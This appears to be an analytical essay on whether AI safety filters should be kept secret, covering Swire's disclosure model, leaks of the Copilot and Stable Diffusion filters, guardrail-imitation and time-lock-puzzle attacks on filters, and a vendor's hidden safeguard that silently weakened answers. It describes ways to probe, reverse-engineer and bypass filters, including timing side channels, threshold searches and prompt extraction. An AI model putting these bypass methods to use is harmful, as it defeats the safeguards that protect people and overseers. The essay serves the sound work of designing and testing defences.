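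Modern critics of secrecy accept part of this. Hall and colleagues concede that hiding a well-built system can make its weaknesses harder to find, but they object to relying on secrecy. They warn of a false sense of security and point to decades of experience in which secrecy indirectly weakened designs. In *The Non-Security of Secrecy*, Schneier (2004) is harsher, writing that secrecy usually contributes only a false sense of security. But Hall and colleagues report that he has also cautioned that opening software to inspection helps only if people study it and its developers fix the flaws promptly.

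Papernot (2018) argues in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* that keeping a model's design secret adds little protection, because someone may leak the model or attackers may build a substitute from its answers. He also notes that most research at the time ignored the resources attacks require, probably because it focused on image classifiers, whose inputs attackers can change freely and almost instantly. A company can weaken the argument about substitutes by making each attempt take more resources, but it can't rule out a leak.

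The legal scholar Peter Swire tried to work out when each side is right. In a 2004 article described in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, he distinguished four cases based on how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
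| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military secrecy | Information sharing |

Secrecy may be useful for some facts about a filter and not others, so a company shouldn't treat the whole filter as simply open or secret. Publishing the policy for Fable 5's cybersecurity filter helps professionals a lot and gives attackers little that they couldn't guess, so it resembles the open-source case. The timing of account reviews is closer to a military secret. Access to the filter's weights would help both attackers and researchers looking for gaps, which is a reason to share them only with selected testers such as AISI.

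Swire's model also explains why secrecy often fails to protect computers. A hidden trap works best against the first attack, before attackers know where it is. Secrecy is far less effective when attackers can easily return and learn from each attempt. Swire's examples include firewalls and mass-market software. A safety filter has the same problem if anyone with an account can see its verdicts.

Attackers can't always test a system as often as they like. In a 2004 exchange on a security mailing list (*Re: Security & Obscurity*, Aitel 2004), Dave Aitel objected that attackers can run any program as many times as they need. Swire replied that this isn't true of a program on someone else's system if attackers lack continuous access to it. Commercial language models fall in between, because attackers have access until the company notices them and closes their accounts.

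The most uncertain part of the model is how much attackers learn from each attempt. Shostack, in *Swire on Disclosure*, argues that this is harder to estimate than Swire allows, and that a defender who underestimates it will make bad decisions. Swire agreed in a comment that the estimate is often hard, but named surveillance as one clear case where secrecy matters. He had already separated surveillance from other defences in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001). Offline monitoring is a form of surveillance, so on his model the case for secrecy is strongest for a layer that watches for probing without blocking anything. Even supporters of open source keep some defences hidden, such as stealth firewalls, according to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, which summarises Swire's later work.

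Pavlovic (2011), in *Gaming security by obscurity*, questions Kerckhoffs's principle. In poker, a player hides two kinds of information: the cards, and habits such as how often they bluff. Kerckhoffs's principle allows a defender to hide only the key, which corresponds to the cards. Pavlovic argues that defenders can improve their odds by also studying an attacker's habits and obscuring their own.

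He illustrates this with a game in which two players with equal forces fight over territory. Each can see the other's next move only in areas between points they already control. A defender who only pushes back at each attack eventually loses, because the attacker surrounds the territory and can see its weakest point. A defender who gives up a little ground as bait sees more of the attacker's moves and wins in the long run. Letting a suspicious account continue while recording its requests follows the same strategy.

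Pavlovic calls this game a toy model. The defender wins only if it starts with enough territory and the attacker keeps taking the bait. Pavlovic also warns that profiling opponents produces false positives and recommends setting the thresholds high. The game gives clearer support for learning about attackers than for hiding the defence, since the winning defender gains by seeing more of the opponent.

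### Whether a filter can contain a key

Kerckhoffs's principle permits secret keys, so a private layer would satisfy it if some part of the filter worked as a key. It isn't obvious whether any part does, because keys and programs are both strings of bits. Pavlovic explains that keys are easier to hide than programs because encrypted data only has to stay secret, while a disguised program also has to run. A company that keeps its filter on its own servers avoids some of this difficulty, but the filter still has to respond to attackers' requests.

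A good key has a huge number of equally good alternatives, takes almost no effort to replace, and stays secret when used. The table applies these conditions to three parts of a filter.

| Possible key | Many equally good alternatives | Cheap to replace | Stays secret in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier weights | No | No | Only partly |
| Threshold | No | Yes | No |
| Random seed | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a sound generator |

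Secret weights protect a filter less well than a secret key protects a good cipher. An attacker can often get past the filter without knowing its weights, whereas breaking the cipher generally requires the key. A classifier may have billions of weights, but almost every possible combination would make a useless filter. The useful combinations come from training, and filters trained on similar examples tend to share gaps. Each verdict an attacker sees also reveals a little about the weights, and replacing them takes computing time, new tests and another check for false positives.

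A threshold is easy to change, but only a narrow range of settings gives tolerable error rates. An attacker who has a copy of the guard model and knows how it scores each request can also find the threshold quickly. Each verdict can halve the range in which the threshold might lie, so seven verdicts locate it to within 0.01.

A random seed is a number that determines a program's apparently random choices, such as which filter checks which account this week. A 128-bit seed has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ equally good values, and the company can replace it instantly. With a cryptographic generator, someone who sees the choices can't work out the seed. The seed meets all three conditions, but what it protects may be worth very little. If the company has only five filters, an attacker who can beat one of them succeeds about a fifth of the time without knowing the seed, and a request that gets past all five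 always succeeds. The number of filters with different gaps limits the protection, however long the seed is.

Unlike a lock, a public filter has to let in ordinary users who have no key, so an attacker needs only a harmful request that looks enough like a harmless one. Verified access is closer to what Kerckhoffs had in mind, because a professional's login credentials can be random, replaceable and hard to guess even if the company publishes how the login system works.

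### The case for a private layer

None of this rules out a private layer, because a defence can be useful without being as strong as a cipher. The argument for one has five premises:

1. People who can test a fixed filter for long enough will find a way past it.
2. An additional filter with different gaps will stop many of the requests that get through.
3. If attackers can't see that filter's verdicts, they can't tune their requests against it.
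4. The company can keep the verdicts secret for long enough to matter.
5. A filter that attackers can't probe needs a smaller safety margin, so it blocks fewer harmless requests.

If all five are true, a company should put a private filter behind its public one, provided the cost is reasonable.

AISI's tests are strong evidence that fixed filters fail. But that is a reason to limit how often attackers can test a filter, which a company can do openly with rate limits and account closures. A private filter that never changes is also fixed, so it will fail too once attackers learn how to test it. Supporters of private filters can reply that cheap accounts make open limits less effective, so an additional defence could still help.

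The company can measure whether the private filter has different gaps by testing it on every known bypass of the public filter. If 60% also get past the private filter, it is probably a poor investment. A low figure would be encouraging, but not conclusive, because it covers only known bypasses. New ones may get past both filters more often, especially if both were trained using the same constitution and the same collection of attacks.

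Hiding a filter's verdicts is hard because an attacker who receives a useful harmful answer knows that every filter let it through. A company can still disguise why other attempts failed. Invisible verdicts should offer more protection in biology than in cybersecurity, because an attacker can test hacking code by running it, while an untrained person has no easy way to check an answer about a dangerous pathogen. However, quietly giving worse answers also misleads any honest user whom the filter misjudges.

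Nobody can predict how long the secrecy will last. Shostack's warning applies here, since a company that expects attackers to need months may relax its other safeguards and then find that they needed only a few days. To guard against this, the company can decide whether a model is safe to release by assuming that attackers know everything about the private layer, and treat any protection the layer provides as a bonus. This satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle, but it weakens the case for the layer, because the company can't use it to justify releasing a more dangerous model.

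Anthropic, which originally hid one of Fable 5's safeguards from users, has claimed that an invisible safeguard can be narrower and so cause fewer false positives. This is plausible because attackers who can see which requests a filter blocks can search for harmful ones just outside its boundary, so the company has to block many harmless requests nearby. If attackers can't find the boundary, the company can block fewer of those harmless requests.

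But a safety margin guards against the classifier's own mistakes as well as probing, and hiding the verdicts doesn't prevent those mistakes. A company that narrows a hidden filter's margin will miss more harm because of them, and has to hope that secrecy prevents more harm than the narrower margin lets through.

The benefit to ordinary users is also hard to verify. People can't complain about a block they never see, so complaints would fall even if the filter made as many errors as before. The company would need to run the visible and invisible versions on the same labelled requests and compare their false positive rates. Even if the narrow filter did better, its advantage would last only until attackers found the boundary. The company would then have to widen the margin again, which would block harmless requests that used to pass.

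## How hidden filters become known, and what secrecy cannot fix

Outsiders can learn about a hidden filter from its effect on replies, the people who work on it or copies of the software. The table lists the main channels.

| Channel | What outsiders can learn | What reduces the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | Where the boundary lies, one request at a time | Delayed or hidden verdicts; limits on blocked requests |
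| Wording and response times | Which component blocked a request, or that an extra one exists | One refusal text; replies sent on a fixed schedule |
| Changes after an update | Which gap the company has just closed | Several changes in one release |
| Staff and contractors | Potentially everything, including the filter's existence | Fewer people who know the whole design; secrets that are easy to replace |
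| Copies on users' machines | The complete filter | Running it only on the company's servers |

Users can infer a filter's verdicts even if they never see a refusal. In *Copilot stops working on gender*, a discussion on GitHub's forum, programmers reported that GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as people type, stopped making suggestions around the word "gender". They inferred that the company had banned the word. They didn't have to probe for the filter, because it interrupted their normal work. One of them worked in the fashion industry, where age and gender are ordinary categories of data.

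Response times can also reveal a hidden filter, but more slowly. Suppose the filter adds 50 milliseconds to some replies, and reply times normally have a standard deviation of 500 milliseconds. The delay is too small to detect in a single reply, but it can be found by comparing the averages of two groups of *n* replies. The standard error of the difference is 500 × √(2/*n*) milliseconds. With 1,800 replies in each group, that is about 17 milliseconds, small enough for a 50-millisecond delay to stand out. Adding random delays only increases the number of replies needed, and doubling the standard deviation quadruples it. Sending all replies on a fixed schedule removes the timing difference but slows the service for everyone.

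Anyone can detect updates to a hidden filter by saving old requests and sending them again. If 12 verdicts out of 1,000 change overnight and all 12 concern the same subject, the company has probably repaired something there. Combining repairs into a weekly release makes them harder to tell apart but delays each one by three and a half days on average. In the earlier example of four bypasses a month, each used 50 times a day, that delay would allow another 700 harmful uses a month. Few companies should accept that increase to hide what they have repaired.

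Keeping a layer's existence secret also depends on the people who know about it. Engineers, reviewers of flagged conversations, contractors who label training examples and outside testers may all know. The more people know, the less likely the secret is to last. Suppose each person has a 0.2% chance per year of revealing it, a rate invented for illustration. If 200 people know, the secret has a 67% chance of lasting one year and a 30% chance of lasting three. With 20 people, the chances are 96% and 89%. After a leak, the company can change a threshold, but it can't make the filter's existence secret again.

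Rules written into a model's own instructions can also leak, because the model can repeat them. In *GitHub Copilot Chat leaked prompt*, Willison describes how a user got Copilot's chat version to reveal its hidden rules, including a rule against revealing them. He recommends not trying to prevent such leaks, since trying only makes them more embarrassing. A separate guard model that returns only a verdict can't recite its policy to a user.

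### Two secrets that came out

In 2021, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, found a list of 1,170 blocked words in the Copilot software that users installed on their own machines. GitHub had stored each word as a hash, a code that is computed from the word and is hard to reverse.

Hashing hides a long random key well but an English word badly, because there are so few words that anyone can hash a whole dictionary and look for matches. At a million words per second, 500,000 candidates take half a second.

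According to NYU's *Banned*, the blocked words included "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist". Dolan-Gavitt called the approach "really just a list of bad words" and thought some entries were there to avoid embarrassment rather than to protect users. The list was of little use to attackers, who could already test any word by typing it into Copilot. Ordinary programmers probably gained more from the leak, since it explained why the tool sometimes stopped working.

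Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI released to the public in 2022, came with an undocumented filter against explicit images. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out what it blocked. The filter uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts pictures and phrases into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that a picture and its description get similar ones. It compares the picture's embedding *v* with 17 stored embeddings *c*₁, …, *c*₁₇ by computing

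cos(*v*, *c*ᵢ) = (*v* · *c*ᵢ) / (‖*v*‖ ‖*c*ᵢ‖),

which is higher when the two are more alike. If the result exceeds the threshold *τ*ᵢ for any of the 17, the filter blacks out the picture. Three more embeddings stand for especially sensitive subjects, and a picture close to any of them lowers all 17 thresholds.

The filter's code and embeddings were public, but the phrases used to make the embeddings were not. Rando and colleagues ran a list of likely words through CLIP and compared the results with the stored embeddings. They recovered 15 of the 17 phrases exactly and found near-perfect matches for the other two. All 17 concerned nudity or sex, and none covered violence or gore. After publishing, the researchers learned that a plain list of the phrases was available in an online repository belonging to LAION, an organisation that builds public datasets. Nothing linked the repository to Stable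 Diffusion, and the developers hadn't mentioned it when someone asked them directly about the hidden phrases.

Keeping the phrases secret had protected almost nothing. People who ran the model on their own computers could remove the filter, and Rando and colleagues found that it could be bypassed without knowing the phrases. Anyone who generated a violent picture could also see that the filter didn't block violence.

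Because the phrases were hidden and undocumented, people who built applications on the model couldn't easily tell that they needed a second filter for violence. Knowing the phrases helped explain some strange mistakes. The filter blocked 8 of 15 harmless pictures of Donald Trump in a swimsuit but none when the researchers substituted other people, because CLIP places pictures of him close to one of the blocked phrases.

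The developers said they hid the phrases to spare users from explicit content, not to stop attackers. Rando and colleagues accept this as a valid reason but think the drawbacks outweigh it. They recommend that companies document their filters openly, publish a list of known failures and name a contact for reporting new ones. In Swire's terms, the 17 phrases belonged in the open-source category, since publishing them would have helped defenders a lot and attackers very little.

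Both filters ran on users' machines, where a filter is hardest to keep secret, so their exposure is poor evidence of how long a filter on a company's own servers would stay hidden.

### Imitating a filter from its replies

People can copy a filter's behaviour even when the filter is kept on a server. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) used replies from ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 to build working imitations of those services' safeguards, for less than $85 in fees.

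The imitations reportedly matched the originals' rules at a rate above 0.92, but this figure comes from a multiple-choice test of ethical values, not from comparing which requests each filter blocks. Two systems can agree on nearly every ethical question and still block different requests. Models from different companies may also agree on many such questions even if neither imitates the other.

Yao and colleagues found a larger gap in another test in the same paper, where Llama Guard scored the replies for toxicity. Lower scores mean safer replies.

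| Service | Bypass attempts: original | Bypass attempts: imitation | Prompt injections: original | Prompt injections: imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.025 | 0.201 | 0.164 | 0.219 |
| DeepSeek | 0.114 | 0.277 | 0.151 | 0.239 |
| Qwen3 | 0.054 | 0.294 | 0.213 | 0.253 |

On bypass attempts, the imitation of ChatGPT scored eight times as high as the original. On prompt injections, the imitations came much closer to the originals, partly because the originals did worse. The replies reflect each model's trained refusals as well as any separate filter, so the study can't show how much of the filter the imitations captured. But even a rough copy can help an attacker, because only a few of the attacks prepared on it need to work on the original.

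Yao and colleagues suggest watching for probing, withholding or blurring replies to unusual or high-risk requests, and changing the filter's rules so that a copy of it goes out of date. They don't test any of these defences.

A private layer with delayed consequences doesn't affect the replies, so this kind of copying would miss it completely.

### What a filter with less computing power cannot detect

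*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some language models, no filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones if it uses much less computation than the model. This limit holds even if the filter is kept perfectly secret.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is quick to create but slow to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. In the version that Ball and colleagues use, the creator multiplies two large secret primes, *p* and *q*, to get *n*, and picks a random number *r*. The puzzle consists of *n* and *r*, and its solution is

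*r*^(2ᵗ) mod *n*,

the remainder after squaring *r* a total of *t* times and dividing by *n*. The creator knows *p* and *q* and can take a shortcut by first reducing the exponent 2ᵗ modulo (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1). Everyone else, as far as cryptographers know, has to do the *t* squarings one after another. Nobody has proved this, but decades of experience support it. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer would break this version, though others may survive.

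The conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), also lists the assumption that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and cryptographers use them to make a puzzle look like random bits.

The proof then has four steps:

1. An attacker's program locks a harmful request in a puzzle that looks like random bits.
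2. Programs that write text normally use random bits to choose their words. The attacker's program uses the puzzle's bits instead and produces an ordinary, innocent-looking prompt.
3. The model in the proof is specially constructed to recover the bits from the prompt, solve the puzzle and carry out the hidden request. It almost always answers innocent prompts normally.
4. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't tell its bits from random ones. It therefore can't tell the attacker's prompt from an innocent one, because doing so would amount to recognising the puzzle.

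Such a filter can pass both kinds of prompt or block both, but it can't separate them.

The attacker doesn't need to know the filter's rules, weights or threshold, or even that the filter exists. In the formal statement, for any source *G* of sufficiently varied innocent prompts, there exist an attacker's program *G*′ and a model *M*′ such that every sufficiently fast filter fails. Because *G*′ and *M*′ are fixed before anyone chooses the filter, the same method defeats all such filters, including ones not yet built. The attacker does need to know what innocent prompts look like and a rough upper limit on how much computing the filter uses.

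The theorem leaves open how much less the filter must compute than the model. If the model takes about *t* steps per token, the theorem covers filters that run in well under *t*^ε steps, for some ε between 0 and 1. When *t* is 10¹², the limit is about a sixteenth of the model's computation per token if ε is 0.9, and a millionth if ε is 0.5. Ball and colleagues point out that most guard models are far smaller than the models they protect, and give the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 as an example. This size gap makes the theorem relevant, but doesn't establish that it applies to any particular guard and model.

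### What the cryptographic result leaves open

Ball and colleagues concede that their constructed model may seem contrived, but they reply that flaws that seemed contrived have mattered before. In 2016, attackers stole over $60 million in cryptocurrency through a weakness that experts had considered a theoretical edge case. The comparison is a good reason not to dismiss the theorem, but it isn't evidence that any commercial model has the hidden mode the proof requires.

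They also argue that one bad model is enough, because an outsider's filter has to work whatever goes on inside the model. This is convincing for a regulator that wants to filter a model it can't inspect, but less so for a company such as Anthropic, which trains both the model and the filter. The theorem covers only filters without access to the model's internals, while Fable 5.1's probe reads the model's activations.

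Ball and colleagues proved that models with this weakness exist, but not that every model has it. The "Always" in Quanta Magazine's headline, *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes*, therefore overstates their result.

An output filter might still catch the attack in the proof, because it reads the model's answer, which is as harmful as the answer to the undisguised request would be. An offline review might also catch it, since the review can use as much computation on a suspicious prompt as the model did.

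Ball and colleagues therefore proved a separate theorem about output filters, which holds even for a filter that uses more computation than the model. It covers answers whose harm nobody can efficiently recognise from the text, such as a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company exclude clients with certain characteristics. They acknowledge that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. A request for a well-known poison is probably close to that easy case, while a long piece of software with a concealed purpose may be closer to the kind the theorem covers.

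These theorems show that certain models and harmful prompts or answers can exist, but not how often anyone would find or use them on a real service. A filter could fail every day for much simpler reasons, or work well for years against attackers who never come close to meeting the proof's conditions.

### What no filter can decide

More computing power would not always help. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, a preprint dated 5 November, study guards with no limit on computing time. They call a guard perfect if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. They prove that, for a model that can produce any finite text, a perfect guard exists if and only if an algorithm can decide whether an output violates the policy.

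If there is such an algorithm, the company can use it as the guard. Conversely, a perfect guard would itself provide the algorithm, since anyone could submit a text and read off the verdict. (A guard may also need to see the prompt, but a search will eventually find one that produces the text, because the model can produce every text.)

A policy that bans a finite list of phrases passes this test easily, because a program can check any text against the list. But no guard can perfectly enforce a policy against all programs that would do something harmful when run. For any program *Q*, one can write a new program that runs *Q* without letting it affect anything, then deletes the user's files if *Q* finishes. The new program is harmful exactly when *Q* stops. A perfect guard could therefore determine whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can do.

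For a policy like this, every guard misclassifies infinitely many outputs. A guard that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. The theorem does not assume an attacker, so keeping the guard secret does not prevent these errors.

The theorem doesn't cover real models, because they stop at a maximum length. They have only finitely many possible outputs, so in principle a complete list of what to block would be a perfect guard. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of 1,000 tokens, and nobody could store such a list. The theorem doesn't rule out a more compact perfect guard for a particular model, but it doesn't show how to find one.

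Companies can sometimes avoid the problem by controlling actions instead of judging text. No guard can always tell from a program's code whether it will delete a file, but a monitor that observes every action and can stop each one only has to block the deletion when the program attempts it. Amer and colleagues prove that such a monitor can perfectly enforce a fixed list of forbidden actions. A company could publish the list without weakening the monitor, as with the rule in Shkolnikov's system. Such a monitor doesn't help when delivering the text is itself the harmful act, as with instructions for making a weapon.

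A guard can make infinitely many mistakes and still make them rarely. Suppose a finite set of outputs accounts for 99.9% of what a service produces. A guard that passes only the permitted outputs in that set would never let a forbidden output through, and it would wrongly block at most 0.1% of the service's outputs. Amer and colleagues show that such a guard exists for any policy and any error rate above zero, although no general method can build one for every policy.

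Attackers, however, look for outputs that are rare in ordinary use. If a share *α* of uses is hostile, each hostile use gets a forbidden output past the guard with probability *σ*, and each such output does at least *λ* of damage, the expected damage per use is at least *ασλ*, however few mistakes the guard makes on ordinary traffic. If one use in 10,000 is hostile, 1% of those succeed and each success does $100,000 of damage, the expected damage is ten cents per use, or $1 million a day for a service with ten million daily uses. The theorem gives none of these three numbers. Estimating *σ* requires tests by people trying to get past the guard, such as AISI's, and a private layer helps against attackers only if it lowers *σ*.

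## What hidden filtering costs users, and how outsiders can test it

A company can't hide a filter from attackers without also hiding it from customers and researchers, most of whom have no harmful purpose. Anthropic ran into this problem within hours of releasing Fable 5, when users learned that one of its safeguards could weaken answers without notice.

### Fable 5's hidden safeguard

Fable 5 came with new classifiers for four subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, and the development of frontier AI models. Distillation means training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities. Users saw a notice when a classifier switched them to a weaker model, except when the subject was frontier model development.

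Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, preserves the system card's original wording, which Anthropic has since replaced. The hidden safeguard covered requests such as building software for the main stage of a model's training, connecting many chips for that training, and designing AI chips. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* describes the target more broadly as work on competing AI models, which could include copying Claude through distillation. But the original wording lists distillation among the visible safeguards, so Anthropic aimed the hidden one at people building advanced models rather than people copying Claude.

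Anthropic gave three examples of how it could weaken an answer. It could change the user's prompt. It could use steering vectors, which are sets of numbers added to the model's internal activations to push its answers in a chosen direction. Or it could use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of weights instead of the whole model.

In each case Fable 5 still wrote the answer. Some reports got this wrong. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), for example, describes a silent switch to a less capable model, which the original wording ruled out. The difference matters because a weakened version of the same model is probably harder to spot than another model, which users may recognise by its style or speed.

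Anthropic didn't publish how much worse the answers became. In a section on the model's welfare, Anthropic reports that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model. The released version did not increase apparent distress, but that doesn't measure answer quality.

The safeguard was supposed to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. For those organisations, the share of requests affected could be much higher. If they accounted for all the affected requests and each sent an average amount of traffic, Anthropic would have weakened at least 30% of their answers. If each sent ten times the average, the figure would still be at least 3%.

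### The objections and the reversal

Complaints began within hours of the release on 9 June. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes several researchers. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, was appalled that Anthropic would reduce his access without telling him. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai complained that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

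In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert also questions the reassurance that few users were affected. He accepts that the share is small but argues that it includes people who study AI outside the leading companies, whose work he considers crucial to keeping the technology safe.

The research firm SemiAnalysis said that Fable 5 was already filtering its work on running AI models efficiently on graphics chips, according to Futurism's *Anthropic Was So Concerned About Its New Mythos-Based Model's Power*. SemiAnalysis could have run into the hidden safeguard, a different filter or an ordinary bad answer, and it had no notice from Anthropic to show which it was.

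Anthropic reversed the policy late on 10 June and apologised. It kept the restriction, but Fable 5 now shows these blocks in the same way as those for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic told Fortune that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers, but gave no estimate of how many.

Anthropic explained its original choice in a post on X: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust" (reproduced in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). Making them robust takes time, and Anthropic wanted to release the model quickly. It also thought a hidden safeguard could be narrower.

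This is an unusually frank description of security through obscurity. Anthropic used secrecy in place of some of the robustness a visible filter would have needed. That might have been defensible as a stopgap if the company had not disclosed the safeguard's existence, subject and methods in a 319-page document. Anyone building frontier models therefore knew which answers to distrust, while people who hadn't looked through the document had no warning.

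Making the safeguard visible addressed Lambert's complaint about secrecy but not Howard's about who may do frontier research. Willison welcomed the change but still wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals.

### Silent switches at OpenAI

OpenAI has also moved users to other models without clearly telling them. In September 2025, it announced that ChatGPT would send conversations showing signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. Later that month, users complained that ChatGPT was switching models in the middle of emotional conversations. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that switching happened message by message and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. Users could therefore find out about a switch only if they suspected one and asked.

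In February 2026, OpenAI began rerouting some requests from GPT-5.3-Codex, its programming model, to the less capable GPT-5.2 when automated classifiers detected signs of suspicious cyber activity. OpenAI described this in its developer documentation, where it also said it was still refining the notices inside the product.

As Anthropic had with Fable 5, OpenAI disclosed that the filter existed but didn't tell users whether it had flagged a particular request. OpenAI's users at least got an answer from a model whose abilities they could test separately. Nobody outside Anthropic could test a version of Fable 5 that was weakened on every question.

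### What each kind of secrecy does to users

Hidden verdicts cause the most direct harm because people act on answers they wouldn't trust if they knew about the filtering. A programmer can look for help elsewhere after a refusal, but may use a weakened answer without realizing it. Suppose a small company asks how to spread a ten-day training run over 64 chips and gets a weakened answer that works but makes the run 20% longer. At $2 per chip per hour, the two extra days cost 64 × 48 × 2 = $6,144. The engineers have no reason to suspect the model, so they may make the same mistake on the next run.

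The safeguard can also make users doubt answers it never changed. Anyone who gets a poor answer about AI chips can wonder whether the company weakened it.

Hidden verdicts distort evaluations as well. If a filter gives a share *q* of test questions to a weaker model, the tester measures

*S* = (1 − *q*)*S*₁ + *qS*₂,

where *S*₁ is the full model's score on the questions it keeps and *S*₂ is the weaker model's score on the rest. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks, Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Mythos 5 scored 88.0%. Because the switches were visible, Anthropic could report that 20.9% of Fable 5's trials had fallen back to Opus 4.8. If the other trials were unaffected, the switch lowered the score by about 18 percentage points in the trials where it happened (3.7 ÷ 0.209). A tester who saw only the 84.3% might conclude that Fable 5 was slightly worse at everything.

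The same error is more serious in a test of dangerous abilities. A hidden safeguard that triggers on the test questions makes the model look less dangerous than it would be if someone got past the safeguard.

Hiding a filter's decision also prevents users from appealing it, because they don't know it was made. A visible mistake is easier to correct. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" made Fable 5 switch models the day after its release. By the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal answer. The article doesn't establish why, but its writer could see the error, publish it and check that it was gone.

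Hidden timing makes it hard to appeal even an obvious punishment, because the owner of a closed account can't tell which request to explain. If the rules are also hidden, the owner can't argue that the request was allowed.

Hidden rules also let a company present a commercial restriction as a safety measure. Anthropic gave several reasons for limiting help with frontier development. In the system card, it said it didn't want to speed up other developers who might have weaker safeguards, and noted that its terms already banned using Claude to build competing models. A spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the safeguards also protected the lead of the US and its allies in advanced chips. In a heading elsewhere in the system card, Anthropic calls the original version "competitive use safeguards".

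None of this proves that the safety reasons were a pretext. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic may legitimately refuse to help its competitors even if its motive is partly commercial. But outsiders could debate this only because Anthropic had published the rule. If a company hides the rule or the filter's existence, outsiders can't question its motive.

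Hiding a filter's weights or threshold harms users much less than hiding its rules or verdicts, because someone who knows the rule and sees the verdict can still report a mistake. Supporters of a private filter face a problem, though, because hiding the verdict is the most useful defense against probing and also harms honest users most.

### Detecting a weakened answer from outside

Outsiders would find an unannounced safeguard like Fable 5's hard to discover by sending random questions, since only about 3 requests in 10,000 would trigger it. A tester who guesses the right subject has a better chance. They can set tasks whose answers a program can check, and compare the success rate with the safeguard, *p*₂, to the rate without it, *p*₁. The number of tasks needed in each group is roughly

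*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

If the safeguard cuts the success rate from 80% to 60%, a tester needs about 80 tasks per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. If it cuts the rate only to 75%, the tester needs about 1,100 per group. A company that weakens answers only slightly is therefore much harder to catch, though it also does less to stop the people it is worried about.

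To use the formula, the tester must be able to run the same model without the safeguard, which usually requires the company's help. The tester could instead compare the model's performance on the suspect subject with its performance on a neighbouring one, but the model may, for example, be worse at designing chips than at programming a website even without the safeguard. Comparing it with another company's model has a similar problem, because the two models may have different strengths.

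### Confidential testing by government institutes

The main reply to these concerns is that a company can hide a filter from the public and still show it to trusted testers. These testers can have both versions of the model and report problems privately. In September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each described such arrangements with AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

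In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, Anthropic reports that it gave the two institutes access to prototypes of its Constitutional Classifiers, the classifiers' scores, internal documentation, and versions of the system that ranged from unprotected to fully protected. The institutes found several weaknesses, including a universal bypass. Anthropic responded to that bypass by restructuring its safeguards rather than just blocking that technique.

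OpenAI published *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* at the same time. It had given AISI prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models without trained refusals, and had let AISI's staff test some safeguards with others switched off. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports about the protections against biological misuse in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Some reports led to engineering changes, and others led OpenAI to train the classifiers further.

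CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. By combining them with an attack on the AI itself, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the agent's session and impersonated the user on websites the user had logged in to. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. This is a good example of what outside testers can add, but it doesn't show how fast a company can repair a safety filter, because that requires retraining a classifier and checking it for new false positives rather than correcting faulty software.

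Anthropic said that access to the scores helped testers refine their attacks, which suggests that ordinary secrecy slows testers down. But neither company had equally skilled teams attack the same filter with and without this access, so we can't tell from their accounts whether the delay is hours or months.

### What outside testers found in Fable 5

Tests of Fable 5's cyber safeguards were run under widely different conditions. Many testers attacked Opus 4.8 running very similar safeguards instead of Fable 5 itself. The table is based on the system card.

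| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours | Harmful answers to single questions |
| AISI, continued | Fable 5's final safeguards | About two more days | Some steps of longer attacks, but no reliable way to complete them |
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours | Two bypasses, each for one task |
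| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No bypass |
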